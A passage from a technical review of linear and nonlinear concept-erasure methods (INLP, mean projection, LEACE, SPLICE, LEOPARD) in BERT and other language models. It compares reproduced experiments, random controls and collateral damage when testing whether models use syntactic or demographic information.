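Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the 2021 experiment on BERT with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. They erased dependency labels, fine part of speech and coarse part of speech, the three properties for which the original data were available. As a control for each eraser, they deleted the same number of random directions. They also ran the restoration test. Mean projection and LEACE used one direction per class, which came to 41, 45 and 12 for the three properties. With the words visible, INLP used 779, 765 and 240. The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word. Before any edit, its accuracy was 94.12 per cent with the word visible and 56.98 per cent with it masked.

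| Erased property | Eraser | Visible: erased | Visible: random | Masked: erased | Masked: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | INLP | 8.74% | 4.67% | 16.96% | 9.24% |
| Dependency label | Mean projection | 79.49% | 93.98% | 44.61% | 56.70% |
| Dependency label | LEACE | 86.82% | 93.71% | 48.20% | 56.54% |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 14.60% | 4.86% | 13.94% | 4.67% |
| Fine part of speech | Mean projection | 65.39% | 93.85% | 34.20% | 56.69% |
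| Fine part of speech | LEACE | 70.96% | 94.01% | 37.60% | 56.58% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 72.95% | 90.21% | 33.29% | 54.29% |
| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | 86.87% | 94.05% | 48.56% | 56.87% |
| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 90.18% | 93.95% | 50.44% | 56.74% |

With the word visible, erasing dependency labels lowers performance by an estimated 85.4 points with INLP, 14.6 with mean projection and 7.3 with LEACE. Failure to remove the labels doesn't by itself explain why the two smaller edits, mean projection and LEACE, had less effect. After either one, a probe predicted the dependency label with 14.33 per cent accuracy, close to the 11.44 per cent from always guessing the most common label and far below the 76.77 per cent before erasure.

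The order of the properties also changes. Dependency labels seem to matter most under INLP, but under LEACE, erasing fine part of speech causes a 23.2-point drop, about three times the drop from erasing dependency labels. Mean projection gives the same order as LEACE. Comparing these two properties is more reasonable than it was in 2021, because the edits now differ by only four directions.

### Why the numbers differ from those of 2021

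In the original experiment, INLP did more harm than random deletion for all three properties. In the reproduction, random deletion did more harm for two of them, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish that BERT uses those two. They attribute the difference between the experiments largely to chance, because the initial weights and random seeds affect how many rounds INLP needs.

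Accuracy with the control for fine part of speech changed the most, falling from 56.47 per cent in 2021 to 4.86 per cent. INLP deletes 45 directions per round for this property, and it ran for 17 rounds instead of 13. The matching control therefore deleted 765 random directions instead of 585, leaving 3 of BERT's 768 dimensions instead of 183. For dependency labels, the control deleted 779 directions, more than the space contains. Accuracy with this control was 4.67 per cent, the same as in the 2021 experiment where both edits deleted everything.

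INLP itself removed fewer directions than these counts suggest. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the rank of the hidden states before and after each edit and found that INLP lowered it by 629 for dependency labels and 617 for fine part of speech. These measurements are rough, since in one case mean projection appeared to raise the rank by 17, which no projection can do. But they indicate that the controls removed well over a hundred directions too many.

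The 2021 results suggest what a better match would have shown. There, accuracy was 56.47 per cent after deleting 585 random directions and 12.31 per cent after deleting 738. Deleting 629 should leave accuracy between those two figures, and so above the 8.74 per cent that INLP left for dependency labels. For fine part of speech, deleting 617 would probably leave BERT well above INLP's 14.60 per cent, since 617 is much closer to 585 than to 738. INLP would then have passed the random control for all three properties, and its 85-point estimate for dependency labels would have looked more reliable than it is.

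INLP's results also varied. For coarse part of speech, it deleted 264 directions in one case, leaving BERT with 61.92 per cent accuracy, and 240 in another, leaving it with 72.95 per cent. Mean projection and LEACE have no random initial weights, so they always give the same edit on the same data. The published figures come from a single run, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that repeated runs gave similar results.

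### Mean projection against LEACE

For every property, mean projection did more harm than LEACE, by 3.3 to 7.3 points with the words visible and 1.9 to 3.6 with them masked. In theory, the two methods delete the same subspace. In the earlier two-feature example, mean projection turned a state into (0, x₂) and LEACE turned it into (0.8x₂, x₂). Either vector determines the other, so the two edits leave the same information in different forms. The same holds for any number of classes.

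Lost information therefore can't explain why mean projection causes a 14.6-point drop for dependency labels and LEACE a 7.3-point drop. The difference must arise because BERT's frozen output layer works less well with the same information after mean projection than after LEACE. If both edits have the same target effect, the extra 7.3-point drop is collateral damage. As with SAL, this damage may come from ignoring correlations between features or from failing to preserve the mean.

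Some of LEACE's 7.3 points may also be collateral damage. But the true effect could instead be larger than 7.3 points, because LEACE replaces each deleted coordinate with the best linear guess from the rest of the state, and this guess might let the output layer use traces of the dependency label that no linear probe can find.

Deleting 12 to 45 random directions never lowered accuracy by more than 0.5 points, so the random control again looks harmless next to either method and can't show that one estimate is twice the other. Random deletion was also a much smaller edit than either method made. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the original and edited states, which is 1 if the edit doesn't change their direction. For dependency labels, it averaged 0.83 after mean projection, 0.92 after LEACE and 0.97 after deleting 41 random directions.

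Their other results allow a fairer comparison. Deleting 240 random directions, the control for INLP on coarse part of speech, also gave a cosine of 0.83 and lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. An orthogonal projection keeps a share of the squared length equal to the squared cosine, so LEACE's cosine of 0.92 corresponds to deleting about 118 random directions. In the 2021 results, deleting 133 random directions lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Mean projection lowered it by 14.6 points and LEACE by 7.3, clearly more than random deletion did, although random deletion spreads the change over many more directions. The evidence that BERT uses dependency labels therefore holds under a stricter control than the one in the paper.

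### Restoring the labels

The table gives BERT's accuracy after Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the restoration test.

| Eraser | Visible: dependency | Visible: fine | Visible: coarse | Masked: dependency | Masked: fine | Masked: coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 87.06% | 92.23% | 96.56% | 61.95% | 63.97% | 64.63% |
| Mean projection | 96.75% | 96.81% | 96.80% | 64.72% | 66.95% | 65.09% |
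| LEACE | 96.58% | 96.83% | 96.79% | 64.41% | 66.80% | 64.78% |

The final accuracies are more informative than the rise in accuracy they emphasise, which was more than 95 points for mean projection and LEACE with the words visible. The starting points are misleadingly low because part of the output layer had to be removed to make room for the labels. For dependency labels, this left LEACE's accuracy at 0.11 per cent instead of 86.82. Adding the labels and retraining took the unedited model to about 97 or 98 per cent in 2021, and mean projection and LEACE came within about a point of that. INLP fell about 10 points short for dependency labels, so it did damage that neither the labels nor retraining could repair.

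Mean projection and LEACE end up almost level after the restoration, even though one had done twice as much damage as the other before it. We should expect this if both leave the same information, because a retrained output layer can adapt to the form in which each method leaves it. The restoration test can therefore reveal INLP's damage but not the difference between the two minimal methods.

This weakens Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' advice to start with mean projection, which requires less computation, and add LEACE if the controls suggest a problem. For dependency labels, mean projection passed both controls but gave an estimate twice as large as LEACE's, so a researcher following the advice would have had no reason to run LEACE.

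### Which predictions still suffer

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also broke down the effect of erasing coarse part of speech according to the type of word BERT had to predict. The table shows the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the twelve types. A negative loss means that accuracy rose.

| Word to be predicted | Unedited accuracy | Loss: INLP | Loss: mean projection | Loss: LEACE |
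|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 88.24% | 79.41 | 67.65 | 67.65 |
| Conjunction | 80.00% | 80.00 | 80.00 | 60.00 |
| Particle | 100.00% | 44.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adposition | 56.52% | 21.74 | 0.00 | −8.70 |
| Noun | 53.85% | 16.24 | 5.13 | −0.85 |
| Verb | 42.31% | 9.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Determiners and conjunctions lose most of their accuracy under all three erasers, which supports the earlier view that these losses are a target effect. For nouns and verbs, the loss nearly or completely disappears under LEACE, so much of INLP's damage to them was probably collateral.

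The result for particles is more surprising, because they were among the words INLP damaged most in 2021, but neither minimal method affects them here. Either much of the earlier loss was collateral damage too, or the test contained too few particles to tell. The samples were probably small, since a loss of 44.44 points would fit 4 particles out of 9.

### A control task with LEACE at every layer

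Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, combined erasure at every layer with a control task. They trained a small transformer to translate English sentences into Japanese and tested it on sentence structures missing from the training data, such as "the girl in the room" as an indirect object. They then searched for a subnetwork, a subset of the model's weights, that handled this structure well, and the one they found translated 91.4 per cent of the test sentences perfectly.

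Erasing information about where phrases begin and end reduced this to almost zero. In the control task, which needs no syntax, a linear probe translated the content words one by one from the final state of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the English sentence. The share of sentences in which the probe got every content word right fell from 87.9 to 83.8 per cent, a drop smaller than the standard deviation across the three training runs. With a second subnetwork, for a different structure, accuracy on the control task fell by 6.8 points, while translation accuracy fell from 57.0 per cent to almost zero.

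Both measures count a sentence as wrong if any part of it is wrong, so they are about equally strict. The large difference between their results is good evidence that LEACE left most information about individual words in place. However, the probe doesn't show whether the frozen decoder, which writes the Japanese sentence, could still use this information. Damage to that ability would also lower translation accuracy.

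### Newer and larger models

Experiments from 2026 extend parts of this comparison to larger language models, but none of those discussed here repeats all of it.

In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) tested whether two models that answer spoken questions, built on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, depend on an internal transcript of the speech. Billa applied LEACE to nine layers at once and concluded that they do. The random control deleted 159 directions, the number of classes in one of the text erasures, but it wasn't matched on energy. Billa also had to switch off the constant term that preserves the mean, so the edit was no longer the smallest one that erases the concept. The mean came from hidden states for audio, and using it on the text that the models generated made them collapse. Preserving the mean is therefore safe only if the states being edited resemble those used to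 fit the eraser.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* found that the choice of eraser changed the result more than fourfold in Qwen2.5-7B. It measured the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities for the two prompts in each of 30 pairs, where one prompt asked whether A causes B and the other whether B causes A. At one late layer, deleting a direction computed from the differences between paired hidden states lowered the divergence by 96.3 per cent. LEACE, fitted to the labels, lowered it by only 21.6 per cent, and deleting a random direction changed it by 0.7 per cent.

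The larger figure need not be mostly collateral damage, because the two methods targeted different things. The first direction came from the same differences that the experiment then measured, so it could capture anything that distinguishes the two prompts, including word order. LEACE removed only what predicts the label. But the paper's other control, a direction computed the same way from nonsense questions, lowered the divergence by 31.7 per cent. LEACE's effect is smaller than that, so it is weak evidence that the model uses the label, even though it is much larger than the effect of a random direction.

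*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) compares LEACE with INLP on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers erased seven traits, such as sycophancy and humour, and trained new probes on the edited states. Averaged over models and traits, probe accuracy was 89.3 per cent before erasure, 66.3 per cent after LEACE deleted one direction and 66.9 per cent after INLP deleted 20. Accuracy was 89.3 per cent after deleting one random direction and 89.1 per cent after deleting 20.

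One direction removed as much readable information as twenty, in line with the theory for two classes. Neither eraser brought the probe's accuracy down to 50 per cent, probably because each was fitted to only 120 examples, which made the estimated class means imprecise. Razdan and Balamurugan generated no text after erasure, so their results don't show whether INLP's 19 extra directions would have harmed the models' answers more.

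## What minimal-change erasure leaves unresolved

The smallest edit that hides a concept from linear probes can still change too much or too little to test whether a model uses the concept. It may disturb something else that the task needs, or leave enough of the concept for the model to go on using it, and LEACE can do both in the same experiment.

### Small changes and nonlinear layers

LEACE aims to change the hidden states as little as possible. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) attributes this aim to the intuition that a smaller change does less damage to other information, but warns that the smallest change may not preserve the information a particular task needs.

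Minimal-change erasure limits damage to a linear readout, since no other affine edit that erases the concept changes the readout less. Holsteg and colleagues erased gender from the last layer of BERT models trained to recognise 28 professions from short biographies, where only a linear classifier followed the edit. The classifier's accuracy was 81.31 per cent before the edit, 81.07 after LEACE, the minimal-change method, and 78.35 after SAL, another linear erasure method.

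With a nonlinear unit, where a change falls matters more than its size. Suppose a unit switches on when a readout exceeds 1. Moving the readout from 0.95 to 1.05 switches the unit on, while moving it from 3 to 1.5 leaves it on, although the second change is 15 times as large.

A smooth function is nearly linear over short distances, so most of LEACE's guarantee should hold if the edit is small enough. But even the smallest possible edit may not be small. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used LEACE to erase dependency labels from BERT, the average cosine between original and edited states was 0.92, which corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees.

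The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser. In the earlier two-feature example, x₁ and x₂ had variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and LEACE replaced x₁ with 0.8x₂. If we apply the same edit to text where the correlation is r, the mean squared change is

1 − 1.6r + 0.64

LEACE's mean squared change is 0.36 when r is 0.8, but 1.64 when r is 0. Mean projection replaces x₁ with zero, which gives a mean squared change of 1 in both cases, so LEACE makes the larger edit whenever r is below 0.4. Researchers can guard against this by fitting the eraser on the kind of text they will test, and by measuring the edit's size on the test inputs too.

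### When the concept and the task go together

If a concept tends to occur together with a feature that the task needs, erasing the concept removes part of the feature. For example, a dataset might have equal numbers of men and women, where 90 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women are professors. The hidden state is (p, g), where p is 1 for professors and −1 for everyone else, and g is 1 for men and −1 for women. The correlation between p and g is 0.8.

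To erase gender, LEACE has to make the average states of men and women equal. It turns (p, g) into

(p − 0.8g, 0)

The first coordinate has lost the part of profession that gender predicts. A male professor's score falls from 1 to 0.2, so a little noise could cause a frozen classifier to predict the wrong profession. The covariance between the hidden state and the profession label falls from (1, 0.8) to (0.36, 0), leaving about 8 per cent of its squared length.

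Holsteg and colleagues measured a similar loss in BERT. They built datasets in which being a professor was correlated with being male to varying degrees. When the two agreed in 90 per cent of cases, as in our example, LEACE kept 7 per cent of the squared length of the covariance with profession, and SAL kept 0.1 per cent.

Their method, SPLICE, prevents this loss. Let C hold the covariances between the hidden states and the concept labels, as before, and let T hold their covariances with a second set of labels that the researcher wants to preserve. SPLICE requires

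PC = 0

PT = T

The first condition is the one LEACE uses. The second keeps the representation's covariance with the other labels unchanged. Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one with the smallest mean squared change, for which Holsteg and colleagues derive a formula. SPLICE makes the same edit as LEACE only if the directions in C and T are perpendicular after whitening.

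The two conditions can hold together only if C and T have no direction in common. If both were multiples of the same vector, the first condition would delete what the second requires keeping. With several classes, this means no nonzero combination of C's columns can equal a combination of T's columns.

In the example, C is (0.8, 1) and T is (1, 0.8). These are close but not parallel, so a solution exists:

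h' = (p − 0.8g) / 0.36 × (1, 0.8)

| Person | Share of data | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | 45% | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| Female professor | 5% | (1, −1) | (1.8, 0) | (5, 4) |
| Man, other job | 5% | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 0) | (−5, −4) |
| Woman, other job | 45% | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.56, −0.44) |

The male professor gets a safer score with SPLICE than with LEACE, but SPLICE moves the female professor far from any state in the original data. The mean squared change is 4.56 for SPLICE and 1.64 for LEACE. If profession and gender agreed for 99 per cent of people instead of 90 per cent, SPLICE would move her to (50, 49). Samanta and colleagues proved that some amplification of this kind is unavoidable when an edit removes one direction and leaves a nearby one unchanged.

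### What SPLICE achieves

In the experiments on professors, Holsteg and colleagues retrained the classifier after each edit and tested it on data where profession and gender were unrelated. As the correlation between profession and gender in the training data grew stronger, SPLICE did better than LEACE and SAL, both overall and on the profession-gender combination with the lowest accuracy.

Those gains depended on regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Holsteg and colleagues prove that without it, a retrained linear classifier makes the same predictions after any projection that deletes the same subspace. SPLICE therefore keeps no more linear information than LEACE, but keeps it in a form that a frozen or regularised classifier can use more easily, so in an amnesic experiment it could reduce the collateral damage caused by changing the form of the remaining information.

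They also tested frozen Llama models on prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had a stereotype score, for how strongly people associate it with men, and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The aim was to erase the stereotype score and preserve the factual score. For each score, they estimated how much a one-unit increase multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", so a value of 1 means no influence. All three erasers reduced the value for the stereotype score from 3.6–4.0 to 0.79–0.88. The table shows the values for the factual score.

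| Model | Unedited | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

For Llama 3, SPLICE keeps the influence of the factual score closest to its original value. For both Llama 2 models, LEACE stays closer, because SPLICE raises that influence by more than half. When Holsteg and colleagues edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, it rose to 78.17 with SPLICE and 26.12 with LEACE. That may be welcome to someone who wants a less biased model, but an edit that makes another cue five times as influential isn't a clean test of whether the model uses stereotypes. Preserving a covariance evidently doesn't ensure that a frozen model will use it in the same way.

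SPLICE helps less when the concept and the task are only loosely related. On the full set of 28 professions, the frozen classifier's accuracy was 81.11 per cent after SPLICE and 81.07 per cent after LEACE. SPLICE can also fail in middle layers. In a test of which person a pronoun refers to, it helped two of three Llama models more than the other erasers did, but its performance got worse as it was applied to more layers. One suggested explanation is that 40 professions may have been too many to preserve. Each eraser was also fitted to the last token of the prompts but applied to every token, and that mismatch may have contributed.

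### Choosing what to preserve

Holsteg and colleagues argue that SPLICE could make interventions on frozen models more precise. But a researcher has to choose what to preserve before knowing what the model uses, and a bad choice can determine the result.

A classifier that predicts profession from the gender coordinate g alone is right for 90 per cent of the people in the example. After LEACE, that coordinate is zero for everyone and the classifier's accuracy falls to chance, so the experiment correctly shows that it relied on gender. After SPLICE, the coordinate is positive for every professor and negative for everyone else. The classifier is now right every time, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that it never relied on gender. This happens because SPLICE has to preserve the coordinate's original covariance with profession, and with gender removed, it can do so only by encoding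 profession in the coordinate.

A researcher can avoid the most serious form of this problem by not preserving the outcome being tested. For example, to test whether a model uses the subject's number to choose a verb form, one could preserve the number of the other noun in the sentence instead of the correct verb form. This protects information known to be distinct from the subject's number without assuming how the model chooses the verb.

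### A deleted direction and a refitted probe

Erasure can also remove too little. Many researchers delete only the direction that a probe found, and *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this can erase little of the information.

The experiments use three tasks in which a network reads a sequence and keeps track of something:

- Parity: whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- S₃: how a series of swaps and rotations has rearranged three objects, with six possible answers.
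- Dyck: how deeply the current bracket is nested, with eleven possible answers.

Jiang trained small four-layer networks with 128-dimensional hidden states. The five architectures included transformers and Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention. In each network, Jiang deleted a probe's direction and trained a new probe on the edited states. In a transformer on Dyck, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion. In a Mamba network on Parity, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 networks, it stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

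The quantity was therefore still available to later layers. If performance falls after such an edit, Jiang argues, the model may only be sensitive to the form the edit disturbed. If performance doesn't fall, the model may be using the quantity through the remaining directions. Neither result shows whether the model depends on the quantity. One extra probe is enough to reveal this problem.

A small example from the paper shows how this happens. Let y be a label with the values 1 and −1, and let the network store it twice:

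h = (y, y)

Suppose the probe uses only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y), and a new probe can recover y from the second coordinate without any loss. The deletion makes a model that uses the first coordinate fail but doesn't affect one that uses the second.

Using the class means instead removes y from the example in one step. The two means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so they differ along the diagonal, and deleting that direction turns every state into (0, 0). Mean projection and LEACE both do this. The same holds for any number of copies, because the means of (y, y, …, y) also differ along a single direction.

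Jiang's argument against deleting a single direction therefore holds for a probe's direction, but not for the direction between the class means of a two-valued concept such as parity. The experiments erase only with INLP, so they do not show whether a minimal edit, such as LEACE or mean projection, would have hurt the models as much.

### Deleting whole subspaces

To erase more, Jiang ran INLP one direction at a time until no linear probe beat chance or it reached a limit of 100 directions in the small networks and 256 in two pretrained ones. As a control, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions. Jiang reports each drop in accuracy as a share of the accuracy above chance, so a drop of 1 means the model was reduced to guessing. The table gives the results for the pretrained models, which have 768 dimensions. Jiang had fine-tuned four copies of each model on each task.

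| Task | Model | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Drop: INLP | Drop: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Dyck | Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Dyck | Mamba-130M | 256 | 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

On Parity, deleting the probe's single direction had removed at most 3.6 per cent of these models' accuracy above chance. Jiang concludes that representations that had seemed unused account for most of the models' performance on the task. The small networks gave a similar result on Parity and S₃, where INLP's drops were between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, and the drops from random deletions were at most 0.039.

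The Dyck result is less clear because deleting a third of the dimensions at random already lowered Pythia's performance by 0.418. The small networks had the same problem at 100 deletions, so Jiang also compared INLP with random deletion at 32. There, INLP lowered the transformer's performance by 0.83, and random deletion lowered it by 0.04. The evidence from the LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, is much weaker, with drops of 0.57 for INLP and 0.28 for random deletion.

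The equal-means theorem implies that complete linear erasure requires deleting only one direction for Parity, at most five for S₃, and at most ten for Dyck. Jiang attributes INLP's failure to reach chance in the pretrained models to the many redundant copies of the target in 768 dimensions, but copies alone wouldn't prevent erasure by a method that deletes the class-mean direction. An experiment with LEACE would avoid the large drops that deleting random directions causes on Dyck, but it would bring back the opposite problem, because deleting ten random directions out of 768 would almost certainly look harmless.

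### Did the subspace results come from lost information?

Only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs reached chance within the limit. Jiang treats the drops in the other runs as a lower bound on the drop that complete erasure would cause. That would follow if the deletions did no collateral damage, but a result from one of the small networks gives reason to doubt that they did none. After INLP had deleted 100 directions from the LSTM on Parity, a new probe could still read parity with 86 per cent accuracy, yet the model had lost 0.965 of its accuracy above chance. Much of the information was still present in a form that the frozen model couldn't use. By Jiang's own argument, a large drop doesn't show that the model needed what was deleted if a probe still works.

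The random subspaces can't settle the question because they match the number of directions deleted but not their energy. Jiang ran energy-matched controls, but only for single directions. These compared each probe direction with the 200 random directions closest to it in variance out of 10,000, ideally within 20 per cent. In all 32 combinations tested, deleting the random directions did at most 0.004 of damage. Jiang infers that the damage from deleting a probe direction came from the particular direction and not from the amount of variance deleted.

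It is unclear how closely those controls matched the probe directions. Jiang widened the band when fewer than 200 directions fell within it, and reports that most probe directions carried tens of times the energy of a random one. Even if all the variance lay along one axis, fewer than 1 random direction in 100,000 would carry 20 times the average energy, so ten thousand draws would seldom produce even one close match, let alone 200. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the damage from removing single directions on Parity. The main text gives a maximum of 4.9 per cent, but the appendix that describes these controls gives 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer.

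A direction's energy is worth checking even when deleting it has almost no effect. In pretrained Mamba, the probe direction for Parity carried about as much variance as a random direction, and deleting it worsened performance by 0.02 per cent. Jiang dismisses this result as uninformative because the edit barely changed the hidden states. A probe trained on rescaled features can produce a direction with this little variance, because converting its weights back to the original scale inflates the coordinates that hardly vary.

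The averages also hide large differences between the four training runs for each combination. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.46 for the small Mamba networks on Parity, with a standard deviation of 0.40. In one of these networks, INLP removed only 23 directions to reduce a new probe's accuracy to 51.4 per cent, and the model's own accuracy didn't fall. The edit came after the last layer, so little computation remained that could have rebuilt parity from subtle traces. Either the final steps used a nonlinear trace, or they used something the probe missed, as seems to have happened when Rozanova and colleagues erased the correct answer.

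That network is also a counterexample to the common inference that a model needs a subspace if erasing it makes a detector fail. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) erased the directions that distinguish a language model's correct answers from incorrect ones. A detector's performance fell to chance, which they took as evidence that the subspace is necessary. This shows that the detector needs the subspace, but not that the model does. Their separate steering experiment is better evidence about the model, because moving the hidden states along such a direction changed hallucination rates by 9.1 percentage points.

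### Traces that only a nonlinear layer can read

A nonlinear layer can still recover a concept after complete linear erasure. Suppose singular nouns are split equally between coordinates of 1 and −1 along some direction, and plural nouns between 3 and −3. Both means are zero, so LEACE removes nothing. But if x is a noun's coordinate, the outputs of two units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) add up to |x|, and any threshold between 1 and 3 then separates singular from plural.

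The professor example has the same gap. After LEACE, the sign of the first coordinate still gives the person's profession, and its size shows whether their gender is the usual one for that profession. Together they reveal each person's gender, so a model with nonlinear layers could still use gender after the edit.

An eraser can close the gap by making the whole distribution of hidden states, not only the mean, the same for every class. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* does this with LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection that minimises a distance between the classes' distributions. That distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. LEOPARD is poor at removing differences in means, so its stronger version first removes them with a LEACE-based projection and then learns the rest.

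The table shows results for a newly trained nonlinear classifier that predicted gender or profession from BERT's edited representations of biographies. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that train a neural network to transform the representations.

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
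| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Chance | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Hiding gender from this nonlinear classifier required deleting 618 or 718 of the 768 directions, compared with one for linear probes, and profession accuracy fell by 14 to 26 points. Because the profession classifiers were newly trained after the deletion, this loss reflects missing information and not just an unfamiliar format. A frozen model would probably do worse, since deleting even 585 random directions badly damaged BERT's word prediction.

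The collateral damage depends on the data. On tweets chosen so that the writer's race was unrelated to sentiment, FaRM and KRaM lowered accuracy at predicting race from 88.0 to 53.7 per cent, while accuracy at predicting sentiment fell only from 75.8 to 73.9 per cent.

### How much of the cost is unavoidable?

When the concept and the task are correlated, no eraser can completely hide the concept without removing some information about the task. In the professor example, suppose that the edited states of men and women were completely indistinguishable. Any classifier would then label the same share r of men and of women as professors. Since 90 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women are professors, its error rate would be at least |0.9 − r| among men and at least |r − 0.1| among women. These bounds add up to at least 0.8, so the average error is at least 40 per cent and accuracy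 on this dataset can't exceed 60 per cent.

Real biographies are less extreme, and a method from October 2026 suggests that much of the loss in the table was avoidable. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an autoencoder whose encoder turns a hidden state into a code and whose decoder reconstructs the state from the code and the concept label. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any statistical dependence between the code and the label. Since the decoder already has the label, the code can omit the concept, but it must contain everything else needed to reconstruct the state.

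On BERT's representations of biographies, this method lowered gender accuracy to about 56 per cent and kept profession accuracy at about 74 per cent. At the same level of erasure, the previous best method, Obliviator, kept profession accuracy at about 56 per cent, or 61 per cent when trained with profession labels. On representations from the language model DeepSeek-7B, this method kept profession accuracy at 76 per cent, compared with 50 to 70 per cent for Obliviator.

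Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is completely independent of the concept, the code keeps all the information except the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the hidden state. They acknowledge that when the two are entangled, perfect erasure and perfect preservation cannot both be achieved. In practice, training also only approximates the proof's two conditions. Near-chance accuracy from a nonlinear probe is reassuring but not conclusive. Jiang notes that earlier work blocked one kind of nonlinear probe and found that another could still recover the concept.

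The method is also hard to use in a test of a frozen model, because the model works on its own hidden states and can't process the code. A researcher could decode every example with the same label, which would return states of the right form without the concept. But the reconstructions would be imperfect, and any error in them could cause collateral damage. Simai and colleagues met this problem when they used the decoder to make Qwen2.5-7B's text less toxic. Errors accumulated when they replaced the whole hidden state at each token, so they kept the original state and added only the difference between its non-toxic and toxic reconstructions.

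Even so, the text became less natural as the edit got stronger. At the weakest reported setting, a toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and the unedited model's perplexity on the generated text rose from 3.44 to 3.81. At the strongest, toxicity fell to 0.018 and perplexity rose to 6.86. The less damaging version also keeps the original state, where traces of the concept can remain, so it doesn't guarantee erasure.
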